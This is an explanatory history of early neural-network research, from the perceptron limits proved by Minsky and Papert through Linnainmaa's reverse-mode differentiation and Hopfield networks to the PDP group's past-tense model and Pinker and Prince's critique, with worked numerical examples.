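Turing's B-type networks could not compute exclusive-or, and neither can a single unit that receives the two inputs directly. Suppose a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ could do it. Then four things would have to be true:

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
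| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so the fourth condition cannot hold. No choice of weights works, so no learning rule can find one. If the four pairs of inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, no straight line separates the two corners where the answer is 1 from the two where it is 0. A function is *linearly separable* if a line (or, with more inputs, a flat surface) can separate its inputs in this way.

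One hidden unit solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. With weights of 1 from the two inputs and a threshold of 0.5, the output unit computes exclusive-or. A Rosenblatt perceptron with such an association unit could do the same, so the claim that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or is misleading. The proof applies to a unit that receives the two inputs directly.

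Researchers knew the limits of single-layer perceptrons years before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show what a single layer could not do, and added that nobody had found a general way to train the layers between input and output. Rosenblatt's *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) listed fifteen open problems, including how to train connections other than those in the last layer, and how to separate a figure from its background, which he counted among the "most baffling".

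### Parity and connectedness

Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the same high school in New York, and their arguments at conferences around 1960 were well known. Papert, a South African mathematician, came to MIT in 1963, and he and Minsky spent several years turning Minsky's doubts into theorems. They published some of their results before the book, starting with *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967). ARPA funded their work through contracts with ONR, which had also paid for the perceptron.

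Minsky and Papert asked how many points of the retina an association unit needs to take input from. A unit that took input from every point could do the whole computation alone, making the network unnecessary. They called the largest number of points feeding any one association unit the *order* of the perceptron. An efficient perceptron should be able to keep the same low order on a larger retina.

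*Parity* means deciding whether the number of active points is odd, and exclusive-or is the case with two points. Minsky and Papert proved that the order must equal the size of the whole retina. On the Mark I, at least one association unit would have needed connections from all 400 sensory units, and the most it could have was 40. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Parity depends only on m, the number of active points, so rearranging the points never changes the right answer. If a perceptron computes parity, its sum will still be on the correct side of the threshold after averaging over all rearrangements.
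2. The averaged sum depends only on m. It is a polynomial in m, and its degree is at most the order of the perceptron. For the exclusive-or network above it is 2m − m², which is 0, 1 and 0 when m is 0, 1 and 2.
3. The right answer changes every time m goes up by one. On a retina with n points, the polynomial has to cross the threshold n times, so its degree must be at least n.

Deciding whether a figure is *connected*, meaning all in one piece, also requires an order that grows without limit as the retina gets larger. Minsky and Papert gave a simpler proof for perceptrons whose association units each see only a small region. They drew a long figure in two pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. No association unit can see both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the perceptron's sum add together. This leads to the same contradiction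 as for exclusive-or. Suppose the original sum is S, the left change adds p and the right change adds q. S is below the threshold and S + p is not, so p is positive. S + q also reaches the threshold, so S + p + q must exceed it, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected.

An ordinary computer program can solve both problems easily. To test connectedness, it can start at any black point, erase that point and everything joined to it, and check whether any black remains.

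David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two patterns, one connected and one not, which are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision but a weaker one of the perceptron as a machine, since people can solve both problems by counting or tracing the lines.

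### What the book said about more layers

The theorems concern perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert wrote very little about networks with more layers. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to these networks, and gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They considered confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem.

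This conjecture was wrong about what layered networks could achieve, but it was reasonable on the evidence of 1969, when several groups had tried and failed to train hidden units. Block answered that Rosenblatt's group had always regarded the simple perceptron as a first step, and that Minsky and Papert had treated it as the finished structure.

### Did the book stop the research?

In 1981, Minsky told *The New Yorker* that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those". Many short histories of AI give much the same account. In 1989, Olazaran interviewed the people involved and found that two of the three main American projects had ended years before the book came out.

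Widrow's group at Stanford turned to antennas and signal processing in about 1965. It had built networks with two layers of adjustable weights but never found a general way to train them. Widrow told Olazaran that he stopped working on neural networks "if anything, for lack of success on that". Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute, a separate organisation, had built a large network called Minos with money from the US Army. Its members could not train a second layer either, and the money was running out by the mid-1960s. They switched to symbolic AI, hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them Lisp, and persuaded ARPA to pay for a mobile robot called Shakey.

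Hardware was another obstacle. Rosenblatt called the motors and wiring of the Mark I "intolerable" for very large systems. Widrow made weights by electroplating, and Rosen's group used magnetic cores. Even so, Widrow's largest machine in the 1960s had only about 1,000 weights.

Rosenblatt continued to work on perceptrons. His progress report from Cornell mentions simulations of perceptrons with additional layers, and circuits for Tobermory, a perceptron named after a talking cat in a short story by Saki. He wanted it to see, hear and speak. But Marvin Denicoff, who also worked at ONR, recalled that his office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000 at the time, while ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA supported symbolic AI, and Rosenblatt never won funding on that scale. Then the Mansfield Amendment to the defence budget for 1970 required military research to have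 a direct military use. A colleague at Cornell said Rosenblatt's grants "melted like summer snow". He died in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his forty-third birthday.

The book therefore cannot have caused most of the decline, but Minsky and Papert may still have contributed to it. Minsky had published criticisms of perceptrons in 1961 and had consulted for Rosen's group. Papert later admitted to "some hostility" behind the research, and said that he and Minsky thought neural networks were a waste of money and effort. Yet Widrow, Rosen and their colleagues mostly gave their own failures as the reason for leaving. They were speaking more than twenty years later, when researchers knew that hidden units could be trained, and this may have affected which failure they remembered best.

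Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people came to read Minsky and Papert's book as a proof against all neural networks because symbolic AI had already won the funding and institutional support. This explains well how an opinion about layered networks came to be treated as a theorem. But Olazaran goes too far when he says that nothing in Minsky and Papert's criticism was "necessarily compelling". They proved their results on parity and connectedness, so only the importance of those results was open to dispute.

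The book probably had most of its effect on people who had not yet entered the field. In the same 1981 interview, Minsky said that he and Papert had left nothing for students to do, and that ten years had passed without another significant paper on the subject. The same was not true of neural networks in general, which Stephen Grossberg in the United States and others studied throughout the 1970s.

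## Multilayer and associative networks before the revival, 1965 to 1982

Research on neural networks continued while symbolic AI received most of the funding. Between 1965 and 1982, researchers in Ukraine, Japan, Finland and the United States found several ways to train networks with hidden layers, or worked out mathematics that later made such training practical. Others studied *associative memories*, networks that recall a whole pattern from part of it. Much of this work appeared in journals that AI researchers seldom read. The field began to revive after 1982, when John Hopfield described an associative memory in terms that other physicists recognised.

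### Ivakhnenko's layered networks

Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa worked in Kyiv and published a book on *Cybernetic Predicting Devices* in 1965. Ivakhnenko developed their approach into the group method of data handling, which he described under that name from 1968. It builds a network one layer at a time:

1. Take every pair of inputs, u and v, and fit the formula a + bu + cv + du² + ev² + fuv to the known answers. The best six coefficients come from ordinary regression, so this needs no gradual learning.
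2. Test each formula on examples that played no part in the fitting, and keep only the best ones.
3. Use their outputs as the inputs to the next layer, and stop adding layers when the error on the test examples stops falling.

With ten inputs, the first layer starts with 45 candidate units. Each layer can double the degree of the final formula, so the eight-layer network Ivakhnenko described in 1971 could in principle represent a polynomial of degree 256.

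One such unit can compute exclusive-or, as u + v − 2uv. The method also avoids the main difficulty with hidden units, because it trains every unit to predict the final answer. But each unit then has to be useful by itself. Suppose the task is to decide whether an odd number of three inputs are 1. Any two of the inputs give no information about the answer, so every unit in the first layer outputs ½, and the later layers receive only that constant.

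Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network researcher who has long campaigned for more recognition of early work, counts these as the first deep networks that could learn (*Who invented backpropagation?*, 2014). His description is reasonable if units that compute polynomials count as artificial neurons. Engineers and forecasters in several countries took up the method, but there is little sign that it influenced the Americans who revived neural networks in the 1980s.

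### Amari's gradient method

Shun-ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematical engineer, wanted a general theory of machines that learn to classify. He published it in 1967 in an American engineering journal, *IEEE Transactions on Electronic Computers*. After each example, Amari's rule changes every weight w by

Δw = −η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss (a measure of the error on that example) and ∂L/∂w is its slope, the rate at which the loss rises as w increases. Researchers now call this *stochastic gradient descent*, because the examples arrive at random and the weights change after each one. The Widrow-Hoff rule is the special case for a single layer and a squared error.

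Amari's theory also covered classifiers with hidden layers, provided that the slope of the error existed. This condition ruled out units with a sharp threshold, which most researchers were using. In a 1968 book written in Japanese, he reported a computer simulation in which a layered network learned to separate classes that were not linearly separable. He then moved on to other problems, and few people outside Japan could read the book.

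Training a large network also requires an efficient way to find all the slopes. Control engineers already had one for problems such as choosing the best flight path for an aircraft. In the early 1960s, Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus worked backwards from the last stage to calculate how a change at each stage would affect the result. According to Schmidhuber, their methods passed information only from each stage to the one before and did not explicitly deal with connections that skip stages.

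### Reverse-mode differentiation

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, found a version that works for any sequence of calculations. A computer rounds the result of almost every operation, and he wanted to know how much each rounding error affected the final answer. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, reports that the idea came to Linnainmaa in a Copenhagen park in 1970. He described it that year in his master's thesis, which was in Finnish.

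Take a formula with two inputs, a = 2 and b = 3, and three operations:

- u = a × b = 6
- v = u + b = 9
- y = u × v = 54

The aim is to find the *derivative* of y with respect to each quantity, meaning how fast y changes as that quantity changes. The calculation starts from y and goes backwards:

| Quantity | How it affects y | Derivative of y |
|---|---|---|
| y | It is the result | 1 |
| v | Multiplied by u, which is 6 | 6 |
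| u | Multiplied by v, which is 9; also added into v, whose derivative is 6 | 9 + 6 = 15 |
| b | Added into v; also multiplied by a, which is 2, to make u | 6 + 15 × 2 = 36 |
| a | Multiplied by b, which is 3, to make u | 15 × 3 = 45 |

If a rises from 2 to 2.001, y should therefore rise by about 0.045, and it does. The table also shows the effect of rounding errors, which was Linnainmaa's question. A rounding error of 0.001 in u changes y by about 0.015.

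One backward pass gives every derivative because each row uses only rows that are already complete. The number 15 includes every effect of u on y, so the rows for a and b can both use it without tracing those effects again. Changing one input at a time and recalculating y would take one run for each input plus the original run, or a million and one runs for a formula with a million inputs. The backward pass takes only a small multiple of the computation in one run, however many inputs there are. Griewank gives the ratio as at most three for formulas that contain only additions, subtractions and multiplications, counting only the multiplications.

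To train a neural network, researchers treat the weights as the inputs and the error as the result. The backward pass then gives the slope that gradient descent needs for every weight.

The method requires a lot of memory, because the computer must record each operation and keep the record until the backward pass reaches it. Linnainmaa (1976), in *Taylor Expansion of the Accumulated Rounding Error*, saved five numbers per operation and suggested storing them outside the main memory. He tested the method on a Burroughs B6700 with a polynomial of degree 1,000. Calculating the derivatives as well as the value took about 20 times as long as calculating the value alone, mostly because of the bookkeeping. But the polynomial had more than 1,000 inputs, counting its coefficients, so estimating the derivatives by changing one input at a time would have taken far longer.

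The first account in English was the 1976 paper in *BIT*, a journal of numerical computing. Linnainmaa did not promote the method as an efficient way to calculate derivatives or connect it with neural networks. Griewank says there was little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s, after rediscovering the method in 1987. Other people also invented the method. By Griewank's account, a researcher named Ostrowski had used it for models of chemical processes about five years before Linnainmaa, but did not publish it until 1971.

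### Werbos's thesis and the 1982 paper

Paul Werbos developed a similar method as a doctoral student at Harvard in the early 1970s, and he had neural networks in mind from the beginning. He later said he was trying to turn Sigmund Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics. Freud thought that if A leads to B, an emotional charge on B flows back to A, and Werbos replaced the charge with a derivative.

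Werbos recalled asking Marvin Minsky for support. He argued that neurons fire in volleys of varying strength, so a model could use a smooth output instead of a threshold. Minsky answered that everyone knew a neuron produced only ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two people who were not biologists. This is Werbos's side, told some twenty years later, but it fits the published research of the 1960s, in which almost everyone used sharp thresholds.

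Harvard's examiners would not accept a thesis on Werbos's method alone. The political scientist Karl Deutsch offered him a practical problem, which was to fit a model of nationalism to data. Deutsch's students had been unable to do it. The standard statistical method was too slow, so Werbos programmed his own, and it worked. His 1974 doctoral thesis, *Beyond Regression*, therefore includes a working application of the method, but to political forecasting. Schmidhuber describes its treatment of neural networks as preliminary.

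The title gave pattern-recognition researchers little reason to read it. Laveen Kanal, a pattern-recognition specialist at the University of Maryland, borrowed a copy from Werbos in 1975, but it ended up under other papers on his desk. He later wondered whether he would have read it if the title had mentioned multilayer neural networks.

Werbos explained how to apply the method to neural networks at a conference on modelling and optimisation in New York in 1981. In *Applications of advances in nonlinear sensitivity analysis*, published in the proceedings the following year, Werbos (1982) listed "neuron modelling" last among the method's uses and told readers to request the details from an office at the US Department of Energy, where he worked. In 1988 he acknowledged that his general version lacked the "concrete, specialized appeal" of David Rumelhart's account, which had made the method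 famous two years earlier.

### Fukushima's neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima worked at the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. His *neocognitron* was a network for recognising shapes wherever they appeared in an image. He published it in Japanese in 1979 and in English in 1980, in the journal *Biological Cybernetics*.

Fukushima took the design from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments on the visual system of cats. They had found simple cells, which respond to a line at a particular place, and complex cells, which still respond if the line moves slightly. The neocognitron alternates layers of two corresponding types:

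- **S-cells** each look for one feature in a small part of the layer below. A whole sheet of S-cells looks for the same feature in different places, using identical weights.
- **C-cells** each take input from a group of neighbouring S-cells in one sheet, and respond if any of them does.

If a vertical line moves one point to the right, a different S-cell responds, but the same C-cell usually still responds. The next layer of S-cells responds to combinations of these features, and each further pair of layers allows larger shifts. In the last layer, one cell responds to a whole shape anywhere in the image.

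The network learned without being told the right answers. The S-cells competed to respond to each image, and the connections that had activated the winners grew stronger, much as in Hebb's theory. The other cells in each winner's sheet received the same new weights. In a computer simulation, Fukushima trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, drawn on a grid of 16 by 16 points, and it learned to tell them apart even when they were shifted or somewhat distorted.

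The 1958 perceptron could not have done this. However, the neocognitron learned features that occurred in the images, whether or not they helped distinguish one digit from another. At the end of the 1980s, Yann LeCun trained a network with a similar layout by backpropagation, which learns features that reduce the network's error.

### Associative memory before Hopfield

Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James Anderson in the United States each published a model of associative memory in 1972. Both models linked two patterns by strengthening the connections between their active units, so that presenting the first pattern would produce the second. The output was a weighted sum of the inputs, with no threshold. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, pointed out that such a network cannot choose between answers. If it has linked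 one stimulus to answer A and another to answer B, a mixture of 60 per cent the first stimulus and 40 per cent the second produces 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B. This output is usually meaningless, and a useful memory would choose A.

Anderson and his colleagues dealt with this in 1977 by limiting each unit's activity. Since the 1960s, Stephen Grossberg had used differential equations to study networks without this weakness. In 1976 he began publishing a theory of how a network could learn new categories without erasing old ones.

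Amari's 1972 paper, also in an IEEE journal, is the closest to Hopfield's. Its units have thresholds, and each unit can receive signals from all the others. The weights come from correlations between units in the patterns to be stored, as in Hebb's theory. Amari proved the conditions under which a stored pattern is stable, meaning that the network returns to it after a small disturbance. He also showed how a network could learn a sequence of patterns, each leading to the next.

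### How Hopfield's network works

Hopfield, a physicist, moved from Princeton to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1980. Clavin writes in *The Roots of Neural Networks*, an article in Caltech's magazine, that Hopfield went partly for its computers and hoped to learn how the brain works, not to build artificial intelligence. The National Science Foundation helped fund the research.

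Every unit in the network can be connected to every other, and the weight from unit i to unit j is the same as the weight from j to i. The original units were 0 or 1, but the arithmetic is simpler in a version that Hopfield also mentioned, where each unit's state s is +1 or −1. To store a pattern x, the network uses the weights

wᵢⱼ = xᵢ xⱼ

so the weight is +1 between two units that match in the pattern and −1 between two that differ. To store several patterns, it adds up the weights for each.

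The units then update one at a time, in random order. Each adds up its weighted inputs and becomes +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the sum is zero, the unit keeps its current value.

Suppose five units store the pattern (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1), and the network starts from a copy in which the last two are wrong. Updating any of the first three changes nothing, because their sums are zero. If unit 4 is then chosen, followed by unit 5, the network recovers the pattern:

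| Step | Weighted sum | State of the five units | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 | 2 |
| Update unit 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 | +1, −1, +1, **+1**, +1 | −2 |
| Update unit 5 | −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4 | +1, −1, +1, +1, **−1** | −10 |

The last column is a quantity that Hopfield called the *energy*, by analogy with physics:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

The sum covers every unit i and every other unit j, so it counts each pair twice, and the ½ corrects for this. A pair lowers the energy by 1 if the two units agree with the weight between them and raises it by 1 if they do not. In the stored pattern all ten pairs agree, so the energy is −10.

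An update can never raise the energy E. The part of E that depends on unit i is −sᵢ times that unit's weighted sum. The update gives sᵢ the same sign as the sum, which makes this part as low as possible. The network has finitely many states, so it must eventually stop. Hopfield pictured the energy as a landscape with a valley for each memory, where the network moves downhill to the bottom of a nearby valley.

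The network can also settle in valleys that do not correspond to any stored pattern. If three of the five units had been wrong, it would have settled on the exact opposite of the stored pattern, which has the same energy. Hopfield stored five random patterns in a simulated network of 30 units and started it from random states. About 85 per cent of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its opposite, and 10 per cent in stable states with no obvious meaning. When he started from a stored pattern with up to five units changed, the network reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90 per cent of the time.

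### How many patterns it can hold

All the memories share the same weights, so they interfere with one another. In one example, a network of 100 of Hopfield's original units stores ten random patterns. When the network is in one of them, that pattern contributes about 50 to each unit's sum, in the right direction. The other nine together contribute a random amount, typically about 21 in either direction. This amount outweighs the 50 and flips a given unit about 0.9 per cent of the time, so the chance that all 100 units are right is about 0.991¹⁰⁰, or 40 per cent. In Hopfield's simulation, the chance was 60 per cent.

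With five patterns, the network almost always recalled each one perfectly. With 15, about half changed by fewer than five units and the rest turned into quite different patterns. Hopfield concluded that a network of N units can hold about 0.15N patterns, so doubling that number takes twice as many units and about four times as many connections. Adding patterns beyond the limit makes the network lose the old memories as well as the new ones, unless it has some way of forgetting.

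### Hopfield, Amari and the physicists

Hopfield's storage rule was not new, and he cited earlier work for it. He also cited Amari's papers from 1977 and 1978, but not the 1972 paper. Hopfield's model differs from Amari's mainly in its energy function and the timing of its updates. Amari's units all update at once, while Hopfield's update one at a time. Suppose two units have a weight of +1 between them, and one is +1 while the other is −1. If both update at once, each copies the other and they swap values forever. If they take turns, the first copies the second and the network stops changing. Hopfield preferred taking turns because there is no evidence that a common clock controls the brain's neurons. But Amari's timing is better for sequences. When Hopfield tried to make his network step through a sequence, it never managed more than four patterns and did not follow even those reliably.

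The energy function attracted physicists because it has the same form as the energy in the Ising model of magnetism, in which each atom is a small magnet that points up or down and influences the others. If some pairs of atoms tend to align and others to oppose each other, the material is a *spin glass* and has many stable states. Physicists had developed powerful methods for analysing spin glasses in the 1970s, and they could now apply them to Hopfield's network. By 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky had calculated the storage limit for very large networks as about 0.138N. Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, explains that recall fails abruptly at this limit, in a phase transition like the one in which a heated magnet loses its magnetism.

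Other physicists had made the connection earlier. William Little and Gordon Shaw compared neurons to magnetic atoms in the 1970s, and Leon Cooper spoke about memory in neural networks at a Nobel symposium in 1973. Bialek argues that Hopfield made progress by "taking a step backward" to equal connection weights in both directions between neurons. This is unrealistic for a brain but guarantees that the network's energy falls. Hopfield's reputation probably helped too, since he had shared a major prize in solid-state physics in 1969.

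Christof Koch, who later joined Hopfield's programme at Caltech, told Clavin that the work led to "a massive influx of physicists into the field". The Caltech engineer Carver Mead said it was the first time people began to think that neural networks might be useful, although the perceptron's military backers and the engineers who used the Widrow-Hoff rule had already thought so.

Hopfield's network had no hidden units, because the stored patterns specify the state of every unit, so it did not solve the problem of training them. If three units are to store the four rows of the exclusive-or table, two for the inputs and one for the answer, every pair of units matches in two rows and differs in the other two. Each weight is therefore zero, and the network stores nothing. In 1983 Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski added hidden units to Hopfield's design, along with a rule for training them.

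## The Parallel Distributed Processing group at UC San Diego, 1975 to 1990

The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland led a group at UC San Diego that developed parallel distributed processing (PDP), a theory of the mind that explains perception, memory and language with neural networks. The group's two-volume book of 1986 renewed interest in neural networks among researchers who had dismissed them since the 1960s.

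### Why psychologists led the revival

Rumelhart received his doctorate in mathematical psychology from Stanford in 1967. At UC San Diego, he and his colleagues Donald Norman and Peter Lindsay built a symbolic computer model of memory and language, which they described in a 1975 book. By then Rumelhart had begun to doubt the symbolic approach. McClelland, an experimental psychologist who joined the department in 1974, had similar doubts.

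*Parallel Distributed Processing at 25* (Rogers and McClelland, 2014) describes the evidence behind these doubts, some of which concerned context. In a typical theory of reading from 1972, the reader detects the features of each letter, then identifies the letters, then looks up the word, finishing each stage before starting the next. Under this theory, the word could not help the reader see its letters, but experiments showed that it does. Context matters in grammar too. In "The bird saw the birdwatcher with binoculars", readers assume the birdwatcher has the binoculars. They assume the same in "The birdwatcher saw the bird with binoculars", although the nouns have changed places and the grammar is the same.

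Rule-based theories also had difficulty explaining exceptions and learning. Most English verbs add *-ed* in the past tense, but *keep* becomes *kept*, which only partly follows the rule. A child may also say both "went" and "goed" in the same conversation, and this goes on for years. Learning would be sudden if a child either had a rule or lacked it.

Newell and Simon had also wanted to model human thought, but they mostly studied puzzles, which people solve slowly and can describe aloud. Rumelhart and McClelland studied skills such as reading, which people perform too quickly to report the steps. They also had detailed measurements of people's errors, which a program that simply got the right answer would not explain. This gave psychologists a reason to try neural networks when most AI researchers saw little need for them.

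### Members and funding

In the late 1970s the National Science Foundation gave Rumelhart and McClelland separate grants to study how context affects perception. Norman obtained money from the Sloan Foundation, a private charity, to bring young researchers from several fields to San Diego. One was Geoffrey Hinton, who had left academia after finishing a doctorate in AI. According to the Golden Goose Award, the programme first rejected him, then called with an offer within two hours of his accepting another job. UC San Diego lists him as a visiting scholar from 1978 to 1980 and a visiting assistant professor from the spring of 1982.

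During the second visit, which lasted six months, Rumelhart, McClelland, Hinton and the physicist Paul Smolensky planned the book. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, came to the group's meetings. Hinton was to be the third editor. He withdrew, a decision he later called "a big mistake", because he thought the future lay in Boltzmann machines, the networks he was developing with Terrence Sejnowski.

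The Office of Naval Research, which had paid for the perceptron, supported the group through several contracts. The System Development Foundation, a private charity, also gave money, and the National Institute of Mental Health paid for a career award to McClelland.

### How context helps to identify a letter

The group's first influential network modeled reading. It addressed an experiment published in 1969 by the psychologist Gerald Reicher. He briefly showed people a word, a meaningless string or a single letter, then covered it with a pattern and asked which of two letters had been in a certain position. If the display was a word, either letter would have made a word. After WORK, for example, the choice might be between K and D, so knowing that the display was a word did not help people guess. People still identified letters more accurately in words than in meaningless strings, or even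 alone.

McClelland and Rumelhart (1981), in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, explained this with a three-level network of units. The lowest level detects visual features, such as a diagonal line. The next has a unit for every letter in each of four positions, and the highest has a unit for each of 1,179 four-letter words. Letters excite the words that contain them, and active words excite their letters in return. Words also inhibit one another, since only one word can be in one place.

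Each unit has an activation, a, which changes in small steps. Let n be the unit's total input, with excitation counted as positive and inhibition as negative, and let r be its resting level. Then

new a = a − 0.07 (a − r) + n (1 − a) if n is positive

and the last term is n (a + 0.2) if n is negative. The second term makes the activation decay towards its resting level, and the last keeps it between −0.2 and 1.

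In one simulation, the network received all the features of W, O and R, but the features of the last letter fitted either K or R. Because WORK is a word and WORR is not, K received feedback from a matching word unit and R did not. If the units for K and R are both at 0.4 and the unit for WORK is at 0.5, the feedback, which has a weight of 0.3, gives K an extra input of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. This raises K by an extra 0.15 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.09 in that step. In the simulation, K began to pull ahead after about four steps and approached 0.8, while R levelled off well below it.

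People also see letters more easily in pronounceable non-words such as MAVE. The network reproduces this effect without any spelling rules. MAVE partly activates words that share most of its letters, such as HAVE and GAVE, and their combined feedback strengthens its letters. Unlike spelling rules, the model also predicted that people would see letters as easily in SLNT, which has no vowel, as in SLET, and in an experiment they did.

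That result is better evidence for the model than its fit to older experiments, because McClelland and Rumelhart had searched at length for parameter values that would reproduce the older findings. McClelland later acknowledged that their model had missed some findings that simpler models based on probability theory could explain. Their model also could not learn, since they had set every connection by hand.

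### The 1986 volumes and distributed representation

*Parallel Distributed Processing* appeared in 1986. It applied a few principles to many subjects, including memory, speech and language:

- Many simple units do the processing together, and no central program directs them.
- Knowledge lies in the weights of the connections, and learning changes those weights.
- A memory is not a stored file. The network reconstructs it from the weights each time.

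The volumes also contained a chapter on backpropagation, which can train hidden units.

The 1981 model had a separate unit for each word. The 1986 volumes instead emphasised *distributed representation*, in which a pattern over many units stands for a concept and each unit takes part in many patterns. In the second volume, Rumelhart and McClelland's chapter *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* illustrated this with a network of eight input and eight output units.

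Each item in their example is a pattern of three active units: one from units 1 to 3, one from units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 items, and unit 1 is active in six of them. The network has to copy the first two active units and swap 7 and 8, so the input 2, 5, 7 should produce 2, 5, 8. The one exception, analogous to an irregular verb, is 1, 4, 7, which should stay the same.

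A few weights can handle both the rule and the exception. For example, output unit 7 could have a weight of −3 from input 7, +3 from input 8, and +2 from each of inputs 1 and 4. It turns on if the weights from its active inputs add up to a positive number.

| Active inputs | Sum at output unit 7 | Output unit 7 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 3 | On | Regular |
| 2, 5, 7 | −3 | Off | Regular |
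| 1, 5, 7 | −3 + 2 = −1 | Off | Regular |
| 2, 4, 7 | −3 + 2 = −1 | Off | Regular |
| 1, 4, 7 | −3 + 2 + 2 = 1 | On | Exception |

Output unit 8 needs the same weights with the signs reversed. Several weights together produce the exception, and they also affect regular items.

Because the items share weights, learning one can disturb another. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and one regular item, 20 times each, and it got each output unit right almost 90 per cent of the time. They then trained it on all 18 items. After 10 rounds it treated the exception as if it were regular. After 40 it still got units 7 and 8 wrong for the exception more than half the time, but after 500 it was nearly always right.

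### The past-tense model

Children learning English go through a similar sequence. At first they correctly use a few common past tenses, such as "came" and "went". Later they start adding *-ed* to new verbs, including invented ones. If an experimenter teaches them the verb "to rick", they will often say "ricked". But they also begin to say "comed" and "goed". Over several years they recover the irregular forms. Many linguists took the errors as evidence that children had discovered a rule, since nobody would have taught them to say "goed".

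Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a network with no explicit rule could go through the same stages. McClelland recalled in the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering David E. Rumelhart (1942-2011)* that they worked out its main features in only a few days together.

The network receives the sounds of a verb and produces the sounds of its past tense. It represents a word as a set of overlapping groups of three sounds. *Came* has the groups (start, k, ay), (k, ay, m) and (ay, m, end). Thirty-five sounds can form 42,875 groups, not counting those that include the start or end of a word, so the designers used 460 units that detect broader features. One unit, for example, responds to any vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, such as *k* and *m*. This is a distributed representation, because each group activates many units and each unit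 responds to many groups.

Another 460 units represent the past tense. Every input unit connects to every output unit, which makes 211,600 weights, and there are no hidden units. The network, the best-known model in the volumes, learned with Rosenblatt's perceptron rule instead of backpropagation, but its output units turned on with a probability that depended on their sums.

Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network on 10 very common verbs, 8 of them irregular, for 10 rounds. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and continued for another 190 rounds. Training took 260 hours of computer time. They tracked the network's errors by measuring how well its output matched each of several possible answers, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved".

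During the first 10 rounds, the network learned regular and irregular verbs equally well. When the 410 new verbs were added, it did worse on the common irregular verbs. Until about round 30, forms such as "gived" and "gaved" were together stronger than the correct form. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Forms like "goed" were much stronger than forms like "wented" at first, but the two types were about equal by round 100. Children also produce relatively more of the "wented" type as they get older.

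The network then received 86 verbs that it had never seen.

| | Regular verbs | Irregular verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 72 | 14 |
| Correct form among the strong responses | 60 | 3 |
| Examples of correct responses | "carped", "mapped" | "wept", "clung" |
| Examples of errors | "typted", "membled" (for *mail*) | "catched", "digged" |

For six regular verbs, including *jump*, the network gave no strong response. "Wept" and "clung" also competed with "weeped" and "clinged". But these are reasonable guesses for a learner who has never heard the right answer. In an earlier experiment, young children gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time. "Membled" is more serious, because Rumelhart and McClelland themselves thought people were unlikely to make that error.

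The timing of the "goed" errors is weaker evidence than it appears, because they started in the same round that Rumelhart and McClelland replaced a mostly irregular set of verbs with a mostly regular one. They admitted that this exaggerated the change in what a child learns from, but argued that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

In 1988, the psychologist Steven Pinker of MIT and the linguist Alan Prince of Brandeis University published a long reply, *On Language and Connectionism*. They praised the model as a "tour de force" because it was precise enough to test in detail, but argued that it failed the test.

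Pinker and Prince objected to both the network's design and its results. The network could not represent certain words, because its input recorded which groups of sounds a word contained but not how many times each occurred. For example, it could not tell "lala" from "lalala". They also found that it could not learn many rules that real languages have, but could learn rules that no language has. They judged that the network had not mastered the past tense, and that it was the wrong explanation for why children start saying "bringed" or "ated". Where it did account for children's errors, they argued, theories with rules explained the facts equally well.

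Pinker and Prince also distinguished two connectionist claims. *Implementational* connectionism is the claim that networks are the hardware on which the mind runs its rules. *Eliminative* connectionism is the claim that the mind has no such rules, and that linguists' rules only roughly describe what the network does. Rumelhart and McClelland had made the second claim for the past tense, and Pinker and Prince concluded that the evidence was against it.

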